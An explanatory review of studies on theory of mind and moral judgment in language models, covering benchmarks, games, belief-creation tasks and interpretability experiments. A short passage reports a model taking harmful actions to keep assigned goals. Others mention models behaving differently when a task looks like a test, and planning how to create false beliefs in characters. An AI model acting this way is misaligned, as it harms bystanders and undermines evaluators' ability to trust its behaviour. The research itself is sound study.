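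Guessing would score about 50%, and with this many stories luck would seldom move the score by more than three points. Llama 3.1 405B scored 10%, which suggests a systematic error. Most likely, it judged Mary by what the reader knows, much as three-year-olds say that Maxi will look where his chocolate really is. Some much smaller models scored close to 50% on this question, but probably only because they were guessing.

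A cruder explanation is that the models answer "not reasonable" whenever a story contains something nasty. SimpleToM can't rule this out, because it has no true-belief controls. The person is unaware of the problem in every story, so the right answers to the first and third questions are always "no" and "reasonable". A program that always gave those answers would score 100% on both questions, as did the small models that Soubki and Rambow trained on the benchmark.

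Gu and colleagues left out stories in which the person knows the truth because a right answer to one wouldn't show whether the model had used the person's belief or just the facts. That is true of a single story, but comparing two versions that differ only in what the person knows would help show which the model used. If a friend has texted Mary about the mould, she should report it, and paying without saying anything would be odd. A model that calls the purchase unreasonable in both versions isn't taking account of what she knows.

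### Reasonable from whose point of view?

The low scores might also come from the word "reasonable". Paying is sensible given what Mary knows, but a reader who knows about the mould can see that buying the crisps is a bad idea. A model that calls the purchase unreasonable may have understood that Mary didn't know about the mould, but taken the question to be about the purchase itself. The full question also says that Mary paid and did not report the mould. People don't usually mention that someone failed to report a problem unless that person could have reported it, so this wording may suggest to the model that she knew.

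People seem to have understood the question as intended. Gu and colleagues asked people the questions about 50 of the stories, and people's accuracy fell much less from the first question to the third than the models' did. They also tried other wordings, such as whether it was "wrong" of Mary to pay, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B never scored above 30%. But all the wordings they list still contrast paying with reporting, and none is about whether Mary acted reasonably given what she knew.

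A few of the stories are also open to dispute. In one, William has an infected spider bite on his stomach, and a co-worker invites him to a volleyball tournament. The question is whether it was reasonable for the co-worker to expect him to accept enthusiastically. The official answer is yes, because the co-worker can't see the bite. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's written reasoning included the fair objection that it's unreasonable to assume anyone will be enthusiastic about an invitation, whether or not they are hurt.

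The prediction question doesn't have this problem. Whatever "reasonable" means, Mary won't report mould she doesn't know about, yet GPT-5 got more than a third of these questions wrong. GPT-4o's reasoning about another story shows how this can happen. A neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned that the snake was dangerous, so the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. It never considered whether the neighbour knew about the snake, although it answered correctly when asked about that directly.

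Gu and colleagues then gave three models various kinds of help. The table shows how often they judged the person's behaviour correctly.

| Help | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 10.0% | 24.9% |
| An instruction to think step by step | 39.2% | 35.2% | 39.4% |
| A reminder of the model's own answer about what the person knew | 42.2% | 25.8% | 84.1% |
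| An instruction to think step by step about what each person is aware of | 86.7% | 79.9% | 77.8% |
| The reminder and the instruction about awareness | 94.7% | 90.7% | 96.5% |

General advice to think didn't help much, probably because a model's reasoning can cover a snake at length without addressing the neighbour. Prompting the models to consider what people know helped a great deal. That may be partly because the prompt indicated which meaning of "reasonable" the researchers intended, so the improvement doesn't show whether the original failures came from poor reasoning about minds or from a different reading of the word.

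Again, the predictions are clearer evidence. The reminder alone raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for predicting behaviour from 67.0% to 96.9%, and GPT-4o's from 49.5% to 82.8%. Both models could use the person's ignorance to predict behaviour, but often didn't without the reminder, which a user who needs a warning about a contaminated burger won't supply.

### How much of the gap can testers recover?

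A model that fails to apply what it infers may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but not use it under ordinary conditions. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* investigated this in October 2026 by measuring how much different kinds of help improved three fairly small open-weight models. It defines the gap as a model's accuracy on explicit questions minus its accuracy on applied ones. On SimpleToM, GPT-5 scores 98.5% on explicit questions and its two applied scores average 52.2%, so the gap is 46.3 percentage points.

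Besides reminders, the researchers tried putting answered examples in the prompt. They also tried test-time training, which briefly trains a small set of added weights on the answered examples before each new question and then resets those weights.

Llama 3.1 8B predicted behaviour correctly 28.9% of the time without help and 63.2% with a reminder. Test-time training alone raised the score only to 37.1%, and the two together raised it to 69.7%, so the reminder, the simpler kind of help, produced most of the gain. Answered examples raised the prediction score to 66.0% but lowered the model's score for judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%, a drop that an average of the two scores would hide.

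gpt-oss-20b improved at judging behaviour, but from a very low starting point. It scored 3.1% without help and 42.2% with examples from other kinds of scenario, still less than a coin toss would. As the researchers note, some of the benefit of such examples may come from revealing which answers tend to be correct. That is a particular risk with SimpleToM, where the same answer is always right.

These results suggest that the models had at least some ability that the ordinary test didn't bring out, though they may have learned part of what they showed from the answered examples. Another benchmark, DynToM, follows how people's mental states change over time. Even with a table listing those states, the best model answered only 42.2% of the questions correctly, so reminding a model of what someone thinks isn't enough if the model can't work out what follows from it.

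The gap between explicit and applied scores also depends on the benchmark. It ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 points on SimpleToM, but from −0.8 to 8.5 on OpenToM, where explicit questions are about a character's attitude and applied ones require several steps of reasoning about beliefs. On DynToM, Qwen2.5 7B scored higher on applied questions than on explicit ones. Only SimpleToM tests the same piece of knowledge with both kinds of question, so on the other benchmarks a difference in scores may just mean that one set of questions is harder.

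The same model's scores on the same benchmark can differ so much between studies that a gap of a few points between two papers means very little. Gu and colleagues reported 54.6% for Llama 3.1 8B's judgments, about twice the 26.2% in the October study. They had the model write its answer, whereas the October study compared the probabilities the model gave to each option. This may explain some of the difference.

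### Predicting a partner and responding to one

In SimpleToM the model only answers questions about Mary. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that benchmarks should test whether a model can adapt its own behaviour to another person's. They call predicting someone's behaviour "literal theory of mind" and responding to it well "functional theory of mind". When people can tell what someone will do next, we assume they will use this in deciding what to do themselves. Riemer and colleagues think we can't assume the same of language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the difference between literal and functional theory of mind a "knowing-doing gap".

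Their simplest experiment was a game of rock, paper, scissors lasting 100 rounds, against an opponent that always made the same move. If the opponent always plays rock, a sensible player will soon notice and play paper from then on. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The researchers measured how far each model fell short of the best possible result, which they call regret:

regret per round = (best possible score − actual score) ÷ number of rounds.

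Playing paper every time gives a regret of 0. Choosing at random earns about 0 points and gives a regret of about 1. The researchers also had each model predict the opponent's moves and calculated what its regret would have been if it had played the best response to its own predictions.

| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
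| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| A simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| A 32B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama 2 70B almost always predicted the opponent's move but played little better than chance. Mixing the three moves evenly is safest against an opponent looking for a pattern, but it misses easy wins against one who always plays rock.

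The reasoning model in the last row shows the opposite pattern. It played almost perfectly but predicted badly. Riemer and colleagues found this puzzling and wondered whether reasoning training reduces a model's ability to predict. The model also played much worse against an opponent whose moves depended on the model's, with a regret of 0.91.

These failures may have little to do with reasoning about minds. Predicting another "rock" after "rock, rock, rock" only requires continuing a sequence, and the simple learning program did it by counting. Llama 3 70B still played imperfectly when the researchers told it the opponent's actual next move, which left nothing about the opponent to infer. Its regret was 0.24, three times that of the learning program. Riemer and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to difficulty reasoning over a long record of earlier rounds.

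The experiment is still good evidence that a correct prediction doesn't guarantee a sensible response, at least in models from 2023 and 2024. Sohail and colleagues found something similar in GPT-4.1, which earned more in their employer game when it had to predict the employer's choice before making its own. Riemer and colleagues accept that prediction can be enough when a person will make the decision. A manager who asks how a client will react to a price rise needs a good forecast, whether or not the model could negotiate with the client.

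### Choosing the same word

Unlike rock, paper, scissors against a fixed opponent, the Epistemic (A)symmetry Schelling Task (EAST) requires a player to consider what others know. A Schelling point is an option that people can converge on without communicating because it stands out to all of them, such as the clock at a station where two friends have lost each other. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) describes EAST, in which two copies of a model each get a profession and the same list of four words. They win if they choose the same word without communicating.

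Suppose one player is a tailor, the other is a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches | It fits both professions |
| The tailor knows the other player is a surgeon, but the surgeon doesn't know the other is a tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, so the tailor should choose the surgeon's word |
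| Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle | It has nothing to do with either profession |

The instructions also tell each player what the other knows. The second condition is harder than the first because the tailor has to set aside both "fabric" and "stitches" and think about how the list looks to someone who has never heard of the tailor.

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models, mostly small or medium-sized open-weight ones. Each played 90 games, covering ten pairs of professions, the three conditions and three sets of instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only leading model tested, chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two conditions. Most of the other models succeeded less than half the time in the first and about 20% to 30% of the time in the second. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in about 6% of games, so these models did better than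 chance but were far from reliable.

When the tailor knew more than the surgeon, most failures came from the tailor, who chose "fabric" or "stitches" as if the surgeon knew about the tailoring. When neither knew the other's profession, players mostly chose the word for their own. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble here unless the instructions told it to think about what the other player knew. Most other models succeeded in only 10% to 30% of games with that instruction, and almost never without it. Some models correctly described what both players knew but then chose a word that didn't follow from it, as in SimpleToM.

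The expected answer in that last condition is debatable. A tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list might guess that the other player works in medicine and choose "stitches", the word that links the two trades. That choice would use the evidence cleverly but still count as a failure. Rocca and colleagues haven't yet tested people, so we don't know how many would pick the bicycle. The second condition gives better evidence, because the tailor knows who the other player is and has a good reason to choose "scalpel".

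Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word lists and classified the models' reasoning. It may therefore have had an advantage as a player, and people need to check its explanations of why the others failed. Each score for a given condition and set of instructions comes from ten pairs of professions, so one game changes it by 10 percentage points. The difference between Gemini and the small models is too large to be explained by this, but smaller differences between models may not mean much.

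### Making someone believe something

In the Sally and Anne story, the model reads about Sally forming a false belief. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, instead asked models to create one. The model might have to make Sally believe that the marble is in the basket when it is in the box. It can't tell her this, but it can move objects and direct characters in and out of rooms. A good plan is to put the marble in the basket while she watches, send her out, and then move it to the box.

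One study tested six models on 600 tasks adapted from ExploreToM. Some required true beliefs, some false ones, and some a belief about another character's belief. Forty people passed two simple practice tasks, then did 15 tasks each by dragging things around the screen with a mouse. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to do better than people. People did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the false-belief tasks.

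For each task, Slater and colleagues also wrote a story in which events led to the same beliefs, and the models had to answer every question about it correctly. The table compares the two versions for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs.

| Model | Passed the questions | Achieved the beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
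| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

GPT-5 scored lowest of these four models on the questions but was by far the best at the action tasks. Its mistakes on the questions also barely predicted its mistakes in action. When GPT-5 failed the questions, it failed the matching action task 27% of the time, compared with 18% when it passed them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 69% and 48%.

Slater and colleagues aren't sure why GPT-5 could bring about beliefs that it couldn't report correctly, but they suggest that training models to act may make them better at tasks that involve acting. Acting may also have been easier in some cases. A model that answers questions has to follow whatever events the story contains, but a model that acts can choose a short, simple route to the same result.

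All six models, like people, did better when the goal was to create a true belief rather than a false one. This difference probably reflects difficulty, because creating a false belief usually takes more planning to keep the character from seeing the wrong thing. Slater and colleagues find the result reassuring because it suggests that models may be better at honest tasks than at deceptive ones, but it doesn't show whether a model would be unwilling to deceive someone. The characters also go wherever the model sends them, and real people may not.

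### Inferring an opponent's beliefs from its moves

The models tested in SimpleToM inferred beliefs well but used them badly. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, found nearly the opposite in GPT-5.4. The model played a simple form of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker wins a round if both players choose the same place, and the hider wins if they choose different ones. Some opponents were programs that estimated the model's next move and adjusted their play accordingly. Because the researchers wrote the programs' rules, they knew exactly what each program "believed" at every point.

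In 54 decisions from recorded games, GPT-5.4 made the best choice 67% of the time when it relied on its own estimate of the program's belief, and 96% of the time when the researchers supplied the actual belief. Supplying the belief also reduced the typical error in its forecasts of the program's next move from about 21 percentage points to 12.

Inferring the belief from earlier moves was much harder. In a separate test with 24 games, GPT-5.4's estimates of what the program believed were typically off by about 16 percentage points, while always answering "50%" would have been off by only 11. Asking GPT-5.4 to state the program's belief before forecasting its move didn't reliably improve the forecast. The same kind of prompt had helped on SimpleToM, but it was little use here because reminding a model of its own estimate helps only if the estimate is good.

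These results don't contradict SimpleToM's. Anyone who knows what a crisp can looks like can tell that Mary is unaware of the mould, but a program's changing estimate is difficult to recover from a short list of moves. Still, a model trained specifically for this task did better with the same information. The supplied belief may also have been easy to use without much understanding, since a hider that expects the seeker to choose the left will probably go right.

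Xie and colleagues also show why winning isn't good evidence of understanding an opponent. With two options, a seeker who thinks there's a 51% chance that the opponent will go left makes the same choice as one who is 99% sure. After training on examples of good moves, Qwen2.5 7B went from losing by an average of 13.5 points per match to winning by an average of 2.3 as a seeker against one of the programs. But in tests on recorded games, a model trained in a similar way still estimated opponents' beliefs less accurately than if it had always answered 50%.

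### Moral verdicts and the model's own conduct

When a model says whether Mary acted reasonably, it is judging someone else's conduct. A model that gives good moral verdicts about others may not follow them itself when it has a task to complete.

Suppose a model has to book a table for Rosa at a restaurant that is full. If someone asks whether it would be wrong to cancel a stranger's booking to make room for her, the model may say yes. But it may still cancel one while working on the task.

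Moral benchmarks that only use direct questions don't test whether a model notices a moral issue by itself. Someone who asks about cancelling a stranger's booking has already raised the issue, so the model only has to give a verdict. During a task, the model has to notice the issue while working towards something else, just as GPT-4o had to think of the neighbour's ignorance without a reminder. If the model cancels the booking, it may have overlooked the stranger, or noticed the harm and given it too little weight. It may also have suspected a test and assumed that the stranger didn't exist.

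What a model says it will do can sometimes predict its actions very well. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave Qwen2.5 32B, an older open-weight model, goals that it could keep only by doing something harmful. In one version, the model stated whether it would do the harm or give up the goal, and then acted. Its answer predicted its action almost perfectly, but it was asked immediately before it acted. A model's judgment that an action is harmful is a weaker guide to what it will do, because it may still take that action.

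How often Qwen chose the harm also depended on how the researchers presented the dilemma. It leaned more towards refusing when they added a fictional setting, and did harm more often when it had to act through a software tool instead of replying in ordinary text. When it had to discover the dilemma by reading a mailbox, it did harm less often, mainly because it often never reached the point of doing the harm or refusing. A tester who counted only harmful actions could mistake this for good judgment.

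A high score on moral questions is therefore reasonable evidence of how a model will answer requests for advice on similar cases, but much weaker evidence of how it will behave when it is the one acting. To test its behavior, the tester has to give the model a task and ask for its moral verdict in the same setting, so that the two can be compared. Even then, the model may behave differently if the task looks like a test, as Slater and colleagues warn about their own tasks.

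## Looking inside the model for how it reaches the answer

Altered stories help researchers judge whether a model keeps track of what Mira saw or completes a familiar plot, but the evidence comes only from the model's answers. With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine the calculations that lead to those answers. Without evidence from these calculations, it's hard to support the claim that a model reaches its answers the way people do.

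A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, has 48 layers with 40 attention heads each. The numbers at the question's last token determine what the model outputs next.

### Reading the activity and replacing it

A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a piece of information in these numbers. To build one, a researcher might run a model on several hundred stories, some in which Mira knows where the violin is and some in which she is mistaken, and record the numbers at one layer. A standard statistical method then finds a weight for each number. For a new story, the probe adds up the weighted numbers and converts the total, z, into a probability that Mira is mistaken:

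p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)).

If z is 2, for example, p is 0.88. If a probe is usually right about new stories, the numbers contain information about what Mira believes, or about something that goes with it, such as the word "unaware". *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) uses probes to look for what a speaker means, and checks for such cues with a classifier that sees which words occur but not their order.

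Even a probe that decodes information from a model perfectly can't show that the model uses it. Similarly, you may be able to tell from a laptop's temperature whether someone is playing a game on it, but you can't start the game by warming the laptop.

Patching tests whether part of a model's activity causes its answer by replacing that part. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) gives a simple example. A model reads that Anna believes a cup is blue, and answers "blue" when asked what she thinks. The researchers then copy in a small part of the activity from a second run, in which Anna believes the cup is red, and leave everything else the same. If the answer changes to "red", the copied part must have caused the change. Researchers can also switch a component off, or use steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers, called a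 direction, to push the answer one way or the other.

*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites a warning from Heimersheim and Nanda that patching shows a component's contribution in one particular setup, not the model's whole method. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* is therefore a little too strong in describing patching as a way to make "definitive causal claims".

### What earlier studies found

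The first results came mainly from probes. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) showed that probes could read from the attention heads of two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, whether a statement was true from a character's point of view and from that of an all-knowing observer. The observer's view was generally easier to read. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found similar information in LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that accepts video, as the model processed videos of characters in a simple grid world.

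Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used patching in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* to work out how Llama-3-70B answers a question about a character's belief. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers coffee. In a second story, Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea. The researchers copied the activity at the last token of the second story into the first, one layer at a time.

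When they copied it from a layer after the 56th, the model answered "tea", so it already contained the drink itself. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. This makes sense if the activity at that stage represents "the first drink mentioned", which is Carla's tea in the second story but Bob's beer in the first. The model seems to track the order in which people, objects and drinks appear, use the question to identify which drink it needs, and then retrieve the word. If one character is described as able to see the other, a further signal adds what that character saw.

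Prakash and colleagues used only stories that the model answered correctly, 80 per experiment, so their results explain successes better than failures. The results also don't show whether the model has a mechanism specific to beliefs or would look up any stored fact the same way.

### The false-photograph control

Psychologists faced the same question about people. Suppose Julia photographs an ice cream van by a pond, and the van then drives to the market place. The right answer to where the van is in the photograph depends on an out-of-date record, as in a false-belief story, but here the record is a photograph rather than a belief. Deborah Zaitchik published a children's test of this kind in 1990, and Bloom and German later used such tests to argue against the false-belief task.

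In adults, researchers compare brain activity during stories about false beliefs and stories about false photographs. The meta-analysis *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* covers 15 such studies. In *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, false beliefs produced more activity than false photographs in several regions, including the temporoparietal junction on both sides of the brain. Researchers usually conclude that people have machinery dedicated to thinking about minds. But subtracting one activity pattern from the other removes any activity the tasks share, so people may also use general machinery for both.

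Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tried this comparison on 11 language models. They switched off the 1% of units that responded most strongly to false beliefs compared with photographs. This didn't lower scores on belief benchmarks significantly more than switching off random units did. Switching off units chosen by comparing hard and easy arithmetic lowered those scores more. Either the models had no separate units for beliefs, or ten stories of each kind were too few to find them.

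Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues had more success in *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), which used 100 new stories per condition and 20 models. Switching off the units they found lowered scores on theory of mind and on understanding implied meaning, slightly more than switching off control units did. In the models they checked further, it had a similar effect on entity tracking (following where objects are and what has happened to them). The units may therefore keep track of information in general, which belief questions also require.

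### Alice, a photograph and a list in Python

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (November 2026), Sahin, Webb and Frankland compared how language models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B, handle beliefs with how they handle photographs and Python code. In Python, a list can have an independent copy or just a second name. If the original list changes, the copy keeps the old value, but the second name gives the new one.

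| Task | The record is out of date | The record is up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck and drives off, then Bob moves it | Alice watches Bob move the truck, then drives off |
| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck, then Bob moves it | Bob moves the truck, then someone photographs it |
| Code | b is a copy of list a, then an item in a changes | b is a second name for list a, then an item in a changes |

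The model has to identify where Alice would look for the truck, where the photograph shows it, or what b now contains. Two other stories, about dyed hair and a library book, also have belief and photograph versions.

Sahin and colleagues wanted to separate noticing that a record is out of date from fetching the answer. To find components involved in noticing, they paired stories that have the same answer for different reasons. In one pair, the answer to both stories is Elm Avenue. In the first story, Alice last saw the truck on Elm Avenue and doesn't know that it has moved to Juniper Lane. In the second, she watched it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue.

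They then copied one attention head's output from the second story into the first. If the head carries only the words "Elm Avenue", the model's answer should not change. If it carries the information that Alice is up to date, the model should become more likely to answer "Juniper Lane", where the truck is now. To find heads that retrieve the answer, they swapped the streets between the stories and kept Alice up to date in both or in neither, so that only the answer differed.

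Repeating this for all 1,920 heads revealed two largely separate groups. The heads that responded to a mismatch were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that fetched the answer were in layers 36 to 46. When both the mismatch and the answer changed, the sum of each head's two separate effects predicted its combined effect with a correlation of 0.98. The same division into two steps appeared in a second model, Google's Gemma-2-27B.

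The researchers next compared the mismatch effects of all the heads across the three tasks, counting negative effects as zero. The correlation was 0.90 between belief and code, 0.85 between photograph and code, and 0.76 between belief and photograph. The effects for the two steps within the belief task correlated at only 0.26. The belief and photograph stories share many words, but the code shares almost none with either, so similar wording can't explain the 0.90 correlation between belief and code.

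Similar patterns could still come from heads doing different jobs in the same places. To test this, Sahin and colleagues selected 22 mismatch heads and measured how their output differed between up-to-date and out-of-date photographs. They then added this difference, scaled to suit the belief task, to the heads' output while the model read belief stories. This raised the wrong location's score relative to the right one's by 23.2 logits (the scores a model turns into probabilities) more than a random direction of the same size did. A direction calculated from the belief stories had a slightly smaller effect, 20.9 logits, even though it was tested on those same stories.

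This table shows how well each direction worked on each task, as a percentage of the effect of that task's own direction.

| Task the model was doing | Belief direction | Photograph direction | Code direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

Transfer is strong for belief stories but much weaker in some other cases, so the three tasks share only part of a mechanism.

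A large change in score also doesn't always change the answer. In a separate experiment, Sahin and colleagues removed a mismatch direction just before the last layers while the model read false-belief stories. The scores moved by 13.5 points towards the wrong location, but accuracy fell only from 97% to 94%. Adding the direction while the model read true-belief stories lowered accuracy from 93% to 64%. Adding a direction calculated after shuffling the true and false labels lowered it to 78%, so about half of the drop to 64% may come from disturbing the model rather than from the mismatch signal.

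The same experiment showed that the mismatch signal works partly by changing where the answer heads attend. Normally, these heads attend mostly to the truck's old location when Alice is mistaken and to its current one when she isn't. Changing the mismatch signal reversed this. When the researchers kept the altered signal but restored the answer heads' original queries, which help determine where they attend, 21% of the change in score disappeared for false beliefs and 58% for true ones. Doing the same to other heads undid only 5% to 7%.

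### Memory, minds or bookkeeping?

If a model had only memorised Sally's story, we wouldn't expect it to use the same heads for a Python list. The results therefore count against the simplest form of memorisation, at least in these models and on these tasks. They don't exclude a very abstract template, such as "when something changes after a record was made, give the old value". In the stories, the out-of-date answer is also always the first place mentioned, so the heads could be tracking position. In the code, the researchers varied position separately, and the mismatch heads distinguished copies of a list from second names for the same list much better than they distinguished positions.

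The results also count against the idea that the model answers these questions with a mechanism used only for reasoning about minds. Steele and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for models with about 7 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model). They found that a model uses a general store to hold the colour Anna thinks the cup is. Altering that store changed answers about the real colour as strongly as answers about her belief. A separate signal, present where the model processes the question, selects between belief and reality. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, they report that models use much the same signal for beliefs, paintings, the past and hypothetical situations.

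Some of the computation may still be specific to beliefs. To identify Alice's belief as out of date, the model must first infer that she didn't see the truck move. A photograph or a copied list requires no such inference. Sahin and colleagues copied the heads' output only at the last token, by which point the model may already have made this inference. Steele and colleagues found a difference at this stage. When the model had to infer Anna's belief, changing who she had seen paint the cup changed the answer in 99% of cases, but when the text stated her belief, this change had little effect.

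Sahin and colleagues accept that belief-specific circuits may exist. They tested only first-order beliefs with a single change, and haven't yet tried the more varied ExploreToM stories. The models they tested, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B, are mid-sized open-weight models from 2024 and had to answer immediately. A current reasoning model might first write down who saw what. Outsiders can't check this by patching if the model is closed.

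### Does a model have a separate faculty for moral judgment?

A language model may complete "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong". A component of the model that changes the answer could be responding to the moral content, to the fact that the sentence judges someone's conduct, or just to the word "morally". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) separated these possibilities in 14 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

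The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases in which one version is better than the other. The moral pairs include comforting or mocking a crying child. A second group concerns manners, such as greeting or avoiding the host of a party, as well as prudence, craftsmanship and the use of evidence. A third group describes things without judging anyone, such as a harvest after good or bad weather. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which at least four agreed with the intended answer and category. Each phrase appeared with and without the word "morally".

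The non-moral pairs were essential. In an initial test on Llama-3.2-1B that compared moral phrases only with neutral descriptions, 442 of the model's 512 heads seemed to respond specially to morality. But nearly every head had a larger effect on the moral phrases, so a larger effect was weak evidence that any particular head specialized in morality. Liga and colleagues therefore measured each head's share of the total effect. If ten heads account for 20% of the effect on both moral pairs and non-moral pairs, such as those about manners, the ratio of the two shares is 1, and the heads have no special role in morality.

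For each model, the researchers took the ten attention heads that had seemed most tied to morality on an earlier set of phrases. On the new pairs, the average ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. Switching these heads off reduced the models' preference for the better version by about a fifth to a quarter, and the reduction was at least as large for the other standards as for morality. In 400 scenarios from ETHICS, switching them off also removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, while switching off random heads removed 1% to 3%.

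The heads appear to be part of a general mechanism for telling good from bad, not just for judging conduct. When the word "morally" was left out, they contributed as much to the answer on phrases like "winning the raffle at the village fair", where something good happens but nobody does anything right or wrong.

Liga and colleagues also examined features, which are patterns that a separate program extracts from a model's activity. Features that had seemed to represent morality mostly responded to the word "morally". When a description of a harvest was followed by "is morally", these features were 70% to 99% as active as they were for a moral phrase.

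When the models had to say what each phrase was "a matter of", they still preferred the standard chosen by the annotators 81% to 92% of the time, which suggests that they could recognise a moral matter. In seven of eight smaller models, removing or replacing the direction that carries this information weakened moral preferences by 2% to 11%, and affected other preferences less or not at all. Morality therefore has a small influence of its own. The evidence comes from short phrases, and mostly from the probabilities of words like "good" and "wrong". When the models had to choose between two options labelled A and B, the ten heads mattered more than every random set in only about half of the models.

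### How models separate kinds of moral concern

Other researchers have looked for distinctions within morality using moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) found separate directions for these five in models with up to 70 billion parameters, using breaches of social convention as a control. Steering along these directions shifted the models' moral judgments in predictable ways.

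In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (August 2026), Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three small OLMo models for these five foundations and a sixth, liberty. Every foundation was easy to detect, but so were non-moral properties such as tense and topic, so accuracy alone revealed little. The directions of the foundation probes had an average similarity of 0.26, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral properties. The models therefore seem to distinguish the foundations while also representing something they have in common.

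That common element may be emotional rather than moral, since sentences about cruelty or betrayal are also upsetting. Reblitz-Richardson hasn't yet run the control with emotional but non-moral sentences, and Liga and colleagues found general good-or-bad machinery that makes this a serious alternative. The theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty should form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The test found no such grouping, but with only six foundations it couldn't have reached the usual level of statistical significance whatever the data.

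Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas that set two foundations against each other, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. The directions for the two foundations explained only about 12% of the direction for their dilemma, compared with about 4% for unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson takes the unexplained part as a sign that the model represents the conflict itself. But each probe learned from only about 16 dilemmas, so much of it could be noise or details of those particular texts. The probes also don't show that the models use any of this to reach a verdict.

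### From a person's intention to the verdict

One experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues comes closer to moral questions that depend on what someone meant. They used stories modelled on Young's, the source of the one about Grace and the white powder, to find units in the models, then switched those units off. This didn't lower theory-of-mind scores clearly more than switching off control units, so the experiment gives little evidence that these models judge intentions with the same units they use for beliefs.

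Raimondi and colleagues used patching to study the Knobe effect, the tendency to call harmful side effects more intentional than good ones. They replaced the activity at one layer of a fine-tuned model with the activity at the same layer of the model before fine-tuning. At certain middle-to-late layers, this was enough to remove the effect, and they conclude that the bias is located there. But a layer's activity includes the results of all the layers before it, so the replacement also removes the effects of fine-tuning on those earlier layers. Before fine-tuning, the Llama model's ratings also hardly depended on the story, so patching in activity from that version may have removed the bias by making the model worse at the task.

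A more direct experiment would use Grace's story. A researcher could copy the model's internal activity that represents her belief from the version where the powder is labelled "toxic" into the version where it is labelled "sugar", keeping the outcome the same. If the model's answers changed to indicate both that Grace thought the powder was poison and that she was more to blame, its verdict would depend on the belief it attributes to her. If only the answer about her belief changed, the model would be inferring what she believed without using it to judge her.
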